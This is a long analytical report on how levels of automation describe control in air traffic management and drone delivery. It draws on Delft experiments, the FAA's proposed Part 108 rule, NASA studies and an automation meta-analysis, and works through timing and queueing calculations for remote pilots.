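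When shortcuts were added to the computer's abilities, the measures based on time and on decisions were closer. Controllers held 48 per cent of the flights under the flow rule and issued about 54 per cent of the clearances. Under the interaction rule, the figures were 45 and 58 per cent. The gap in the first experiment was 28 points, which fits the idea that it came largely from what the computer couldn't do. But the comparison is loose because only the first group could swap flights.

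In a master's thesis from Delft, *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator*, Verkade (2026) went on to build a program that allocates flights automatically. It counts the other aircraft each flight will probably interact with, accounts for how many mixed interactions would result, and keeps a minimum number of flights for both the controller and the computer. In simulations with real traffic data, it consistently assigned the more complex flights to the controller. Two professional controllers then tried it. They reassigned many flights by hand and had little trust in either the program or the automation. They reacted much as the first six had, but two people are too few to settle whether such a program would work.

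### How far ARGOS has got

De Rooij described ARGOS as still in development in 2025. EUROCONTROL's undated *ARGOS Factsheet* also presents it as a future system. ARGOS would propose the best solutions to the controller and carry them out by itself only under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

Controllers now have two of its elements on their screens. Since 2020, menus have used colour to show which heights are occupied. In 2024 the centre added a display of the headings and heights that would stay free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. Both tools help with any flight and leave the decision to the controller, so the centre's first steps along Path B closely resemble Path A. This may be sensible, since controllers get to know the software before they have to rely on it.

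Hendrickx's requirements for the full system are stricter than the legal minimum. The computer must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart and, to allow for prediction errors, plan for them to be at least eight miles apart eight minutes ahead. Hendrickx also expects legal liability to shift from individual operators towards organisations and manufacturers, and from negligence towards product defects. That would partly answer the objection about responsibility, because a controller would have less reason to check every decision the computer made.

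Like Maastricht, DLR wants a computer to work as a controller's colleague. *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents DLR's "Digital Interactive Radar Controller", which would support a person who runs an area without a second human controller. In the last stage of Finck's roadmap, a digital controller handles simple tasks without first getting the person's approval and shows each decision on their screen.

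### Giving each flight its own level

Levels can still describe this kind of shared control if each flight is given its own level. In the first experiment, the controllers' flights would be at level 1 for choosing an action, and the computer's at level 7. Official scales already allow for this. At SESAR JU's level 3, the controller decides which aircraft the software guides, as the six controllers did.

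Level 2 on ARGOS's own scale is the stage at which an algorithm divides the flights between the controller and the computer. De Rooij used an older European scale to describe how actions are decided on at this stage, and needed two entries, level 2 or 3 for the controller's flights and level 6 for the computer's. A centre would be at ARGOS level 2 whether the computer handled a tenth of the flights or nine tenths.

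A list that gives each flight's level of automation is a fair description, and much better than an average. It has to be kept up to date, since nearly half of the flights in the first experiment switched between the controller and the computer. Its bigger limitation is that it describes flights individually, while keeping aircraft apart involves pairs of them.

The airspace typically held 21 flights, which make 210 possible pairs. If the controller had five flights and the computer 16, which is close to the shares in the experiment, ten pairs would be between two of the controller's flights, 120 between two of the computer's, and 80 mixed. Since the controller had to resolve every mixed conflict, it would be responsible for 90 pairs, or 43 per cent, while holding 24 per cent of the flights. If the computer resolved the mixed conflicts instead, the controller's share would fall to ten pairs,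 or about 5 per cent, although every flight would have the same level of automation as before.

Most of these pairs never come near each other, so the count overstates the work. But it shows what the list leaves out, and de Rooij's final experiment supports the same point. The computer had about the same share of flights under both rules, and which flights it had mattered more than how many. A useful description therefore needs to include the level for each flight, the rule for assigning flights, and the rule for handling mixed conflicts.

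### From airliners to drones

Flight-based allocation carries over most easily to large drones that share airspace with airliners. EUROCONTROL (2026) is studying how to bring them into airspace where controllers keep aircraft apart. A centre that divides its flights could treat such a drone as one more flight to allocate. The drone might well go to the controller, because these drones are slower than airliners and their radio link to the remote pilot can lag or fail. In the first Delft experiment, one controller kept control of a slow, low-flying cargo plane throughout the sector, mainly because other traffic just below might have got in its way.

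Dividing flights between a controller and a computer suits small delivery drones less well, because no controller keeps them apart and there may be far too many. A person who can handle 15 aircraft could take only 1.5 per cent of 1,000 drones. That is enough to deal with a few problem flights, but it does little to keep anyone aware of the rest.

The idea makes more sense inside a single company. A remote pilot with twelve drones could take charge of one that has a fault while software flies the other eleven. The company employs the pilot and runs the software, so it can decide in advance which of them gives way if the faulty drone gets in another's path.

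Dividing flights is harder when the aircraft belong to different organisations. If company A's drone flies itself towards the ambulance helicopter, that is also a mixed conflict, because a person is flying one aircraft and a machine the other. The Delft controllers could see both aircraft and move either of them, at least in the first experiment, but the helicopter pilot can move only the helicopter and may not know the drone is there. Under the FAA's proposed right-of-way rules, which aircraft has to give way can depend on whether the helicopter broadcasts its position. A broken transmitter could therefore shift that duty from one aircraft to the other without changing the level of automation of either.

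## Who decides goals, plans and actions over time

Company A's preset rule, which lands its drone when an ambulance helicopter needs the airspace, is at level 7 for choosing an action. But whoever wrote the rule decided, perhaps months earlier, that clearing the way matters more than delivering the parcel. A single level describes this kind of arrangement only if the same party sets the goals and chooses the actions, and the division of work stays the same over time.

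### Six levels of abstraction

Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction*, proposed a way to record who decides what, and when. Their Joint Control Framework sorts decisions into six levels, from the most general question to the most concrete. Applied to company B's delayed take-off, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | The question | The answer for company B | Who answered it, and when |
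|---|---|---|---|
| 6, frames | What kind of situation is this? | Drones stay apart by sharing plans | The FAA and the industry, years earlier |
| 5, effects | What result do we want? | No two plans overlap | The FAA and the industry, years earlier |
| 4, values | How much is enough, and what gives way to what? | First come, first served | FAA officials and the companies, when they set up the network |
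| 3, generic plans | What sort of solution will we use? | Delay the flight, move it sideways or change its height | B's programmers, when they wrote the software |
| 2, implementation | How does the plan fit this case? | Wait one minute | B's software, just after the supplier found the overlap |
| 1, physical action | What does each object do? | The drone stays on the ground | B's software, at the planned take-off time |

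These are levels of abstraction, not automation. A higher number means a more general question, and either a person or a machine can answer questions at any level. For example, software that set its own priorities would be working at the level of values, while a pilot with a joystick works at the level of physical action. Lundberg and Johansson's name for them, Levels of Autonomy in Cognitive Control, makes them easy to confuse with levels of automation.

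The rating of 8 for company B's software fits the bottom two rows of the table. People decided everything in the rows above, at different times and in different organisations.

To show how control moves over time, Lundberg and Johansson draw the six levels as parallel lines, like a musical stave, with time running from left to right. They mark each point where someone perceives, decides or acts. For example, a tower controller who reads an aircraft's position off the radar is perceiving at the level of physical action. If the controller concludes from that position that the aircraft is ready to land, that is a decision at the level of frames.

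The framework combines three older ones, so its levels have a long history in research on industrial control. When Lundberg and Johansson published it, they had not tried it in a complete design project or measured how hard it is to use. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* applies the same six levels to the control of airliners. This shows that the levels can be used outside drone traffic, but not that two analysts would assign the same decision to the same level.

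### Three minutes and 23 seconds of planning

*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, by Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, applies the framework to drones over a city. The project began with a workshop for four people. Three worked with air traffic control, and the fourth, who flew drones as a hobby, worked with incident management and airport equipment. The researchers identified 19 situations from the recordings that could cause problems, including bad weather, rogue drones, a football match and a fire.

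The participants repeatedly brought up what they called "the Computer in Brussels", a central system that controllers obey but cannot influence. The researchers wanted to know what a person could still decide if such a system ran the drone traffic. They wrote five scenarios and read one to five people with a background in air traffic control at a second workshop. They then built part of that scenario in a simulator.

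In the original scenario, an imaginary controller called Sam deals with two delivery companies whose bases are close together. Their drones keep crossing paths and dodging each other, which wastes energy and makes deliveries less predictable. Sam resolves the conflict while the drones are flying. The researchers moved this work to before the first flight, because by the time the drones are in the air the conflict has already happened.

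In the recorded run, the person playing Sam adds both services to the map after 13 seconds and notices that their routes cross. The simulator then runs the traffic at high speed and marks the predicted conflicts with orange crosses. At 1:33 Sam decides there are too many to ignore and sets a first aim of keeping the two companies' drones from meeting over the bases. Sam puts a no-fly zone around each base that admits only its owner's drones. Conflicts remain between the bases, so at 2:13 Sam sets a second aim of removing those too, and moves one company's flights to different heights. At 3:23 Sam decides that the two services are clear of each other.

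The published timeline of this run lists ten decisions, which all concern frames, effects or values. It also lists six actions and 15 observations, which all concern generic plans or their implementation. Sam therefore kept moving between these levels, judging the situation in general terms, changing something specific and checking the result before judging again. The timeline has no entries at the level of physical action, because the drones steer themselves.

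The four-stage profile does not capture most of this. The simulator shows Sam the traffic (7) and flags the conflicts (7), Sam devises the solution without help (1), and the drones carry it out once Sam has set it (5). Company A's remote pilot has the same profile, (7, 7, 1, 5), but decides whether one drone should continue, leave or land, while Sam decides which airspace two companies may use for as long as the plan lasts.

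The researchers had played the scenario several times and the script already contained the solution, so the 3 minutes and 23 seconds do not measure how fast a controller would work.

### The helicopter and the missing tube

In another part of the scenario, Sam hears on the radio that an ambulance helicopter is approaching the hospital. Sam sets up a temporary no-fly zone for the landing and sends the surrounding drones clockwise at one height and anticlockwise at another. No software proposes this plan and nobody has to approve it, so Sam appears to be in full control.

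One participant in the second workshop then asked what would happen if the helicopter landed somewhere other than the hospital. The group discussed a no-fly zone that moves with the helicopter, a fixed temporary zone, and a tube of air reserved for the helicopter. The first two fit the system's basic idea that drones fly freely wherever there is no restriction. The tube belongs to a different idea, in which traffic follows a network of set routes.

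If the designers built the system around free flight, without tubes, a controller who suddenly needs a tube cannot create one. The controller can place no-fly zones anywhere, but the designers decided years earlier that zones would be the available tool. A rating for choosing an action doesn't reflect that decision, because it depends only on who picks from the available solutions.

The discussion also showed that nobody had settled how to prioritize flights, or who should do it. An ambulance helicopter clearly comes before a parcel, but other cases are harder. Lundberg and colleagues ask whether the air traffic controller, the drone company or the Computer in Brussels should weigh fast deliveries against noise. Whoever does so also needs an agreed way to measure noise, or the parties will disagree about whether a limit has been reached.

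The arrangement is clearer in conventional air traffic. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* describes how airlines, airports, air forces and others all take part in decisions that balance safety against capacity, but one supervisor or controller typically makes the final decision. The two priority levels that the companies around Dallas adopted settle part of the question for their own network, but they rank only drone flight plans, not helicopters.

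### Why control at one level can prevent control at another

Lundberg and colleagues define human autonomy as freedom to reason without being constrained by authority or preconceptions. They argue that a person cannot have it at every level at once. A controller who could steer every drone would have no time to plan ahead or reconsider what kind of situation it was. A decision about goals or priorities also limits what everyone at lower levels can do. For example, once Sam approves the plan for the two delivery companies, the companies have to follow it.

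They therefore chose not to let controllers steer individual drones. In their view, this can increase human autonomy because it frees controllers to work on plans and rules. On the usual scales, it would count as a reduction. Both can be right if the machine takes over steering while the person takes on planning, which nobody had time for before.

The benefit lasts only while the person does the planning. Lundberg and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to automate Sam's decisions as well, for example by training software on them. The controller would then need new ways to see how the software reached its decisions and to change them.

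The evidence for this argument is limited because it comes from a single design case study. Nine people attended the two workshops, the researchers analysed one episode in detail, and nobody tested the system in the field. The missing tube shows that this kind of problem is possible, but the study can't show how often it would occur or whether controllers would do better without the ability to steer.

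A later series of experiments, reported in Janisch's Delft dissertation *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (2026), comes closer to testing this. Controllers had a job much like Sam's around a simulated Rotterdam airport. In the first experiment, nine controllers could turn squares of a grid into no-fly zones to protect airliners, helicopters and light aircraft, and software rerouted the drones around the zones.

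Most of the controllers used the zones to steer individual drones instead. They placed a zone in a drone's path to make it pass behind a landing aircraft, or surrounded the drone with zones so it had to circle. The software often responded in ways they didn't expect. A controller might want a zone for only a minute, but the software had no information about how long it would last and could send the drone on a long detour. A zone aimed at one drone also diverted any others due to pass through it. Drones and crewed aircraft came within 600 metres of each other nine times, and more than half of these incidents involved ambulance helicopters.

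Janisch later added commands for individual drones, such as an order to circle or land. In the final experiment, seven of the ten controllers steered drones one by one, while the other three closed off large areas and let the software choose the routes. The seven had 16 of the 17 losses of separation, in which a drone and a crewed aircraft came too close. This fits the idea that steering individual drones leaves controllers less attention for the overall traffic situation.

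It is weak support, however, because the controllers chose their own approach, the groups were small, and two of the seven had no losses. The tools were also better suited to closing off areas than to steering, so the seven may have struggled because of the tools rather than a lack of time. Nine of the ten thought that managing the drones' airspace should be a separate job from controlling the tower's traffic.

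### Changing the level during operation

Controllers in the Delft experiments also changed how they divided the work as they went along. In the second experiment, two controllers handled crewed aircraft as well as the no-fly zones. Both closed off large areas when they were busy and steered individual drones when they had time, so no single level of automation would have described the whole session.

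Researchers who work with levels address this with adaptive automation, in which the level changes during operation. Typically the machine takes on more work when the person is overloaded and gives it back later. If the person changes the level, as the Maastricht controllers did when they handed flights to the computer, researchers often call the system adaptable rather than adaptive.

Adaptive automation is well established in research on air traffic control. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) studied automation that adjusts to the controller's workload and supports separate stages of the task. Twenty years later, *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) still described when and how to trigger the support as the main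 design challenges. Designers are also still working out what controllers need from such systems, the subject of *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026).

Adaptive automation deals well with the problem that a single level may not stay accurate. Suppose company A's remote pilot chooses how each drone responds to an alert, but the preset rule takes over whenever three alerts are open at once. The choosing stage then goes from level 1 to level 7 and back. If the company records when these changes happen, an inspector can see whether the pilot or the rule determined the drones' responses when the helicopter arrived.

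The record doesn't show who decided that three alerts were too many. Someone at the company probably made that value judgment long before the flight. The company could also change the rule so that drones continue past a helicopter instead of landing. That change would matter to the helicopter's pilot, but the levels and the times of the switches could stay the same.

A change of level can also overstate how much control a person has gained. Lundberg and Johansson describe a design in which an operator sees a map of congestion over a city and sets a limit on it. The software then keeps some drones on the ground to stay within the limit, and the operator can overrule these decisions one drone at a time. Overruling moves the level for that take-off decision from about 8 down to 1, but an operator busy approving single flights may stop watching the congestion limit, which affects every drone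 in the city.

Defenders of levels could respond by giving each of the six levels of abstraction its own level of automation and recording how each one changes. This would work quite well, because the record would show both the kind of decision and how much of it the machine makes. In company B's case, people would make the decisions in the top four rows and software those in the bottom two. The record would also need the names and dates in the table's last column, because decisions in the upper rows constrain those below. If the companies replace first come, first served with another rule, many later delays will change, but B's software can change one delay without affecting the rule.

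## Supervising in name and being able to intervene

Company A is at level 1 for choosing an action, because its remote pilot alone decides whether a drone continues, leaves or lands. This rating describes the job the company has given the pilot, but it describes what happens over the suburb only if the pilot notices the alert, works out a response and gets a command to the drone before the helicopter arrives.

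### Responsibility, authority and ability

Being "in control" of a flight can mean having responsibility, authority or the ability to intervene. A responsible person or company must answer for the result. Someone with authority is allowed to decide what the aircraft does. Someone with the ability to intervene can notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out in time. A pilot in a cockpit usually has all three, so people rarely need to distinguish them.

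When a drone loses its radio link, the pilot still supervises it in name but cannot intervene. Suppose the link to A's drone fails as the drone approaches the main road. Under the company's manual, the pilot is still in charge and may know exactly what the drone should do, but no command will reach it. The onboard software makes the drone continue, circle or land according to a rule that someone wrote before the flight.

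*A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a NASA paper by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, analyses lost links for larger uncrewed aircraft, such as cargo planes. It extends the framework that combines automation with the locus of control. The paper gives one party the "primary role" at each stage of keeping aircraft apart, meaning the authority to perform that stage, and notes that a party with authority is not always responsible.

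Once the link is lost, the aircraft must take the primary role, however early anyone notices the conflict. The pilot can no longer plan a solution or carry one out, but can still tell controllers and other pilots where the aircraft is probably heading. This helps most if the aircraft's behaviour is predictable. If every drone without a link flew home at a known height, for instance, others could keep out of its way.

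Sakakeeny and colleagues leave open whether the pilot should remain responsible for an aircraft that has authority over its own path. Blaming the pilot would be unfair if the pilot could do nothing, but if nobody is responsible, nobody has much reason to check the lost-link rule before take-off. One option is to hold responsible whoever could have changed the outcome earlier, in this case the company that chose the rule and perhaps the manufacturer that programmed it.

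For company A, the division might look like this:

| Situation | Who answers for the flight | Who may decide | Who can still move the drone in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link works, helicopter minutes away | Company A | Remote pilot | Remote pilot or software |
| Link works, helicopter seconds away | Company A | Remote pilot | Software |
| Link lost | Company A | Software, under the company's rule | Software |

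In the second row, the pilot has the authority to intervene but is no longer able to. The company's documents could give the first two rows the same level of automation, since the pilot's official job is the same.

### One pilot and ten drones

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October profile in *MIT Technology Review* of Trevor Wischnewsky, a remote pilot who oversees Flytrex deliveries in the shared airspace around Dallas. He works in an operations centre and follows drones within a three-mile radius, using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors. The drones fly themselves, and at the busiest times he watches up to 10 at once.

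Flytrex requires its remote pilots to hold the FAA's drone pilot certificate and take a several-week FAA-approved course so that they can take over a drone if needed. Weather is the most common hazard. Wischnewsky recalled that the wind once picked up seconds after a drone took off, and that Wischnewsky intervened and the drone returned safely.

The pilot in this case was able to intervene, but the conditions were favourable. The drone had just taken off and was close to its base, when a pilot has good reason to be watching it. A gust at the far end of one route while another drone is taking off would be a harder test. One remembered success also doesn't show how often such interventions come too late.

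In 2019, Flytrex had one person for each drone (Mims, 2019, *Wall Street Journal*). Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, expected one person to handle a dozen drones eventually, but he thought that for at least another decade, a human would have to stay attentive throughout each flight.

Seven years later, the number of drones per pilot has nearly reached Bash's dozen. A pilot who divides attention equally among ten drones can give each one six seconds a minute. Bash wanted a person there for the "really long tail of really weird situations", and an unfamiliar situation will probably take far more than six seconds to understand.

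### Fifteen seconds before a collision

Suppose A's drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a helicopter approaching at 40. The distance between them shrinks by 60 metres every second. If the drone detects the helicopter 900 metres away, they will meet in 15 seconds (900 ÷ 60) unless one of them turns.

The pilot gets only part of that time. Say the software takes two seconds to confirm the detection and raise an alert, the pilot's command takes one second to reach the drone, and the drone needs five seconds to move clear. The pilot then has seven seconds to find the right drone on the screen, understand what is happening and choose a manoeuvre. These times are only illustrative, but the same sum works for any others:

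detection distance = closing speed × (system time + pilot's time + manoeuvring time)

A pilot who needs 30 seconds would need a sensor that detects the helicopter at 60 × (3 + 30 + 5) = 2,280 metres. Doubling the range from 900 to 1,800 metres would triple the pilot's time, from seven seconds to 22, because the other steps would still take eight seconds. At 480 metres, the pilot would have no time. A company that buys a cheaper, shorter-range sensor can therefore leave the pilot unable to prevent a collision, even if the pilot's job description stays the same.

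Sakakeeny and colleagues also move authority from one party to another as time runs out. They list who should have the primary role in working out a solution in three circumstances:

| Time before the conflict | One pilot per aircraft | Several aircraft per pilot | Link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | Controller | Remote pilot | Aircraft |
| Less | Remote pilot | Software on the ground | Aircraft |
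| Very little | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft |

When one pilot is responsible for several aircraft, the controller loses the primary role even if the conflict is far off. The pilot may be too busy to answer the controller promptly, so the pilot has to keep the aircraft apart with help from software. As the conflict gets closer, the pilot also becomes too slow to respond, and the software on the ground takes over.

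The table comes from reasoning about who would have time to act. Sakakeeny and colleagues don't test it or give times in seconds for the handovers. They ask at what point relying on the pilot stops being safe. The sum above gives an answer for one imaginary drone. Answering it for real drones would require measured times for each sensor, link and aircraft, and for pilots with a realistic number of other tasks.

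A level of automation for collision avoidance must therefore be stated with the time at which it applies. If A's software recommends a turn and waits for the pilot's approval, level 5 is a fair description while the helicopter is two minutes away. If the drone is programmed to turn by itself once the pilot has run out of time, the same function is then at level 7.

### When the pilot is already busy

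The seven-second figure also depends on the pilot being free when the alert comes. If each of ten drones needs one minute of attention every 20 minutes, the pilot is busy half the time. If the calls for attention come at random, about half of them arrive while the pilot is dealing with another drone.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay. If every call takes the same time *s* and the pilot handles calls in order, the average wait is

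*ρs* ÷ 2(1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of time the pilot is busy. With *ρ* at 0.5 and *s* at one minute, the average is 30 seconds. It includes the calls that get attention at once, so those that have to wait do so for a minute on average.

| Drones per pilot | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 90 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
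| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Increasing the number of drones from 10 to 15 triples the average wait, although the pilot still appears to have a quarter of their time free. Each drone has the same level of automation in every row.

With ten drones, about 47 per cent of calls would wait more than seven seconds. If one of those calls is the helicopter alert, the pilot has the authority to steer the drone clear but gets to the alert too late to do so.

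A real pilot would probably drop a routine task for an urgent alert if the display made the urgency obvious, which would avoid many of these delays. But the pilot would still use some of the seven seconds to leave one problem half solved and make sense of another.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because calls often come at the same time. If the wind rises over the whole area, all ten drones may need attention at once. A pilot who spends a minute on each would not get to the last one for nine minutes. A single command to bring every drone home would be much quicker, although one of them might be safer landing where it is.

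Sharing the drones among several pilots also helps. When each pilot has ten drones of their own, the pilot is already busy when half of the calls come in. If two pilots share 20 drones, both are busy for about a third of calls, and if four pilots share 40, all four are busy for about 17 per cent. These figures assume that the calls vary randomly in length around an average of one minute. The drawback is that the pilot who answers may never have looked at that drone before.

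Sakakeeny and colleagues illustrate how uneven the demands can be with a pilot near Fort Worth who is responsible for four cargo aircraft. The first has just taken off, the second is approaching the busy airspace around Dallas, the third is taxiing at Waco, and the fourth is joining the traffic at a small airport without a control tower. Each might use a different kind of radio link. The pilot has to talk to controllers about three of the aircraft and listen to a shared frequency for the fourth.

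Their alternative has four pilots for the same four aircraft. The aircraft taking off and the one at the small airport each get their own pilot, because either may need a fast response. The remaining two pilots share the other two aircraft, with one in command and one helping. This saves no staff at that moment, but a company could use the same approach to give each aircraft more or less attention as its flight progresses. The company would need a clear rule about who is responsible for which aircraft, since two free pilots could each assume the other has answered an alert.

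### Who would answer for the flight under Part 108

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would divide responsibility, authority and the job of intervening among several parties. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the drone-training company Pilot Institute, describes the operating company's responsibility for its drones as part of an FAA strategy to hold operators accountable for compliance.

Under the proposal, a company's operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safe and secure operation of all its drones. The current US rule for small drones uses almost the same words for the remote pilot in command of a flight, but the supervisor's work is closer to that of a chief of operations and might never involve steering a drone.

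The flight coordinator's job would include intervening if necessary to keep conditions safe, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (beyond visual line of sight). The fact sheet lists both positions under companies with an operating certificate, which the FAA would require for riskier operations with larger fleets or with heavier or faster drones. Smaller operations, including some parcel delivery, would need only a permit.

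The FAA's 2025 concept requires a coordinator only if the drone's design calls for one, so a company could have a supervisor with final authority over a flight and nobody whose job is to intervene in it. This might be safe if the drone handles every urgent problem by itself, but calling the supervisor a human check on the flight would then be misleading.

The fact sheet gives no maximum number of drones per person. The FAA would assess proposals to fly several at once on a case-by-case basis, which makes sense because the number alone is a poor measure of workload. Ten drones that each need a minute of attention every two hours would keep a coordinator busy for about 8 per cent of the time, compared with half the time in the earlier example.

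Companies would also have to arrange adequate radio coverage, have a procedure for lost links, and report any loss of control or communication to the FAA. Their records would include the time and duration of each flight and the names of the staff assigned to it, so an inspector could work out how many drones a coordinator had in the air at a given moment. The records listed in the fact sheet would not show how long staff took to answer an alert.

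DroneUp, a drone delivery operator, opposes removing the remote pilot from the rules. It calls the term "Flight Coordinator" ambiguous and wants to replace it with "Remote Operational Control Specialist", with more comprehensive training. Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that pilots' associations also object to the lighter training requirements.

The FAA proposes dropping the pilot because the pilot's role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous, and the industry has come to rely on technology instead of human intervention to keep flights safe (proposal quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained*, 2025).

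A pilot's certificate would help more in some situations than others, depending on the time available. It would do little for a coordinator who has seven seconds to respond and two other drones to deal with, but it could help much more when someone has ten minutes to decide whether to bring a fleet home before a storm. The FAA's description of the industry is accurate for the first case but doesn't settle whether a certificate would help in the second.

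The proposal also limits the chance to intervene when some aircraft are nearby. The fact sheet describes drones that automatically detect and avoid "cooperating" aircraft, meaning those that broadcast their position. If the ambulance helicopter is not broadcasting, the drone may never detect it, so neither the software nor the coordinator would have even a few seconds to react. AOPA wants the FAA to require drones that can also avoid aircraft that don't broadcast.

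These roles could still change before they become law. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 8 December that the FAA had missed its 7 December deadline. The rule had been under review since 10 July at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. The drone industry's association, AUVSI, asked the government to publish it together with Part 146, a companion rule for companies that supply traffic services. It also wants a way for companies that now fly under individual waivers to move to the new system.

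### Helping the supervisor to see

Supervisors who can't watch every drone need displays that direct them to the one that needs attention and help them understand what its software is doing. Researchers call automation transparent if people can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Without transparency, a supervisor may have time to intervene but not know whether they should.

In Janisch's Delft experiments, the tower controllers were often surprised by how the software rerouted drones around their no-fly zones, so they had authority but could not reliably get the result they wanted. Explanations from the software would have solved only part of the problem, because the controllers also needed a way to enter how long a zone would last.

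Display designers have to allow for reading time. An explanation is useful to a controller planning the next ten minutes, but a pilot with seven seconds may not finish reading it. For urgent alerts, it would be better to explain the drone's avoidance rules in training, so the pilot already knows what the drone will do.

Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, tested a software assistant for people who supervise several drones. Ten certified drone pilots, nine of whom had also flown crewed aircraft, took part in the NASA simulation. Each supervised four drones mapping a wildfire and the lines bulldozers had cleared to contain it.

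Each pilot completed four trials of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without. In one trial of each pair, a single drone's battery drained too fast. In the other, poor visibility spread over the area and affected all four drones. The pilots could respond with ready-made commands, called plays, which sent drones back to base, landed them immediately or gave one drone's remaining route to another. Half the pilots started with the assistant and half without it.

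The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when the score changed. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it in the menu. The pilot could type "why" to get the reasons, change the play, choose another or do nothing. Without the assistant, pilots had the same plays and battery and weather information, but had to notice the problem themselves.

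| Measure | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather problem | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to the first play, battery | 77.5 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Average time to the first play, weather | 66.8 seconds | 33.5 seconds |
| Pilots' rating of their situation awareness, out of 46 | 27.40 | 27.25 |
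| Pilots' rating of their trust, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.55 |

Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant differences in performance or in the ratings of workload, awareness and trust given after each trial. The effect on how many pilots acted appears larger, but the published results include no significance test for it.

Every pilot tried both versions, so we can compare how each one responded with and without the assistant. In the battery trials, eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't. If the assistant had made no difference, each of the eight would have been equally likely to act only with it or only without it. The chance of all eight doing the same would then be 2 × (½)⁸, or 1 in 128. For the weather problem, the split was five to none, with a chance of 1 in 16. So the assistant probably helped pilots catch the failing battery, but the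 weather result could more easily be luck.

The average times are less useful. They leave out the pilots who never acted, so they understate how much slower the group was without the assistant. The assisted average for the battery problem also covers only five of the ten pilots.

The pilots rated their awareness almost the same in both versions, although most of them missed the battery problem when they worked alone. A pilot who doesn't notice a failing battery has no reason to report poor awareness. Trust ratings were also high in both versions. A company that asks its remote pilots whether they feel in control could therefore get reassuring answers from people who are missing serious problems.

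The study does not show how pilots would respond to bad advice. Nine of the ten followed the assistant's recommendations in both kinds of trial, and the tenth acted before one arrived. Half of the pilots ran their first play without previewing it, which was quick and did no harm in the scripted scenarios. In real operations, if a pilot accepted every recommendation without reading it, the software would in practice make the choices, even though the pilot had the authority to make them. Several pilots wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked, which might encourage people to check them.

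Even the fastest average, 33.5 seconds, would be far too slow for the helicopter. Two aircraft closing at 60 metres a second cover two kilometres in that time. The assistant is better suited to problems that develop over minutes, such as batteries and weather, and the drone would still need its own way to avoid a collision.

On the ten-level scale for choosing an action, the assistant raised automation from about level 2, where the computer lists the options, to level 4, where it recommends one. By that measure, the pilots had a larger role without the assistant, but eight of the ten did nothing when the battery began to fail.

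## Whether the level of automation predicts human performance

The assistant that helped drone pilots catch a failing battery worked correctly in every trial, but automation sometimes fails. Psychologists predict that a higher degree of automation improves the joint performance of person and machine in routine work and reduces the person's workload, but worsens the person's situation awareness and performance when the automation fails. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If they are right, an inspector who knows the level of automation in a company's software knows something about how its staff will cope when that software fails.

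### From choosing to watching

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an early test. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. When the program failed, they had to decide for themselves, and poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control participants had kept while the program was working.

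Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive thinking. Someone who picks a route has to compare it with the alternatives and may later remember what was wrong with them, while someone who watches a program pick the route may never make the comparison. Fading skills, inattention and poorer feedback from the machine could also slow a person down.

### Eighteen experiments and a rank correlation

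Later experiments produced conflicting results, and many were too small to be conclusive. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch. Few of the original papers had reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, and then from worst to best performance. Two conditions shared a rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

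The team then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment has three levels of automation, and performance ranks 1, 3 and 2 from the lowest level to the highest, with 3 the best. There are three pairs of levels to compare. Performance improves from the lowest level to the middle one and from the lowest to the highest, but gets worse from the middle to the highest. Two pairs go up and one goes down, so

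τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1/3.

A tau of 1 means that performance improves with every step up, and −1 means that it gets worse with every step. The meta-analysis averaged the taus for each measure:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

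All four averages have the predicted sign, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Routine performance improved with automation in 12 of the 16 experiments, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. Performance after a failure got worse in five of the nine experiments that measured it. The average for situation awareness only just reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold. For workload, the published probability of a chance result is 5.6 per cent, but recalculating it from the 12 published taus gives about 11 per cent.

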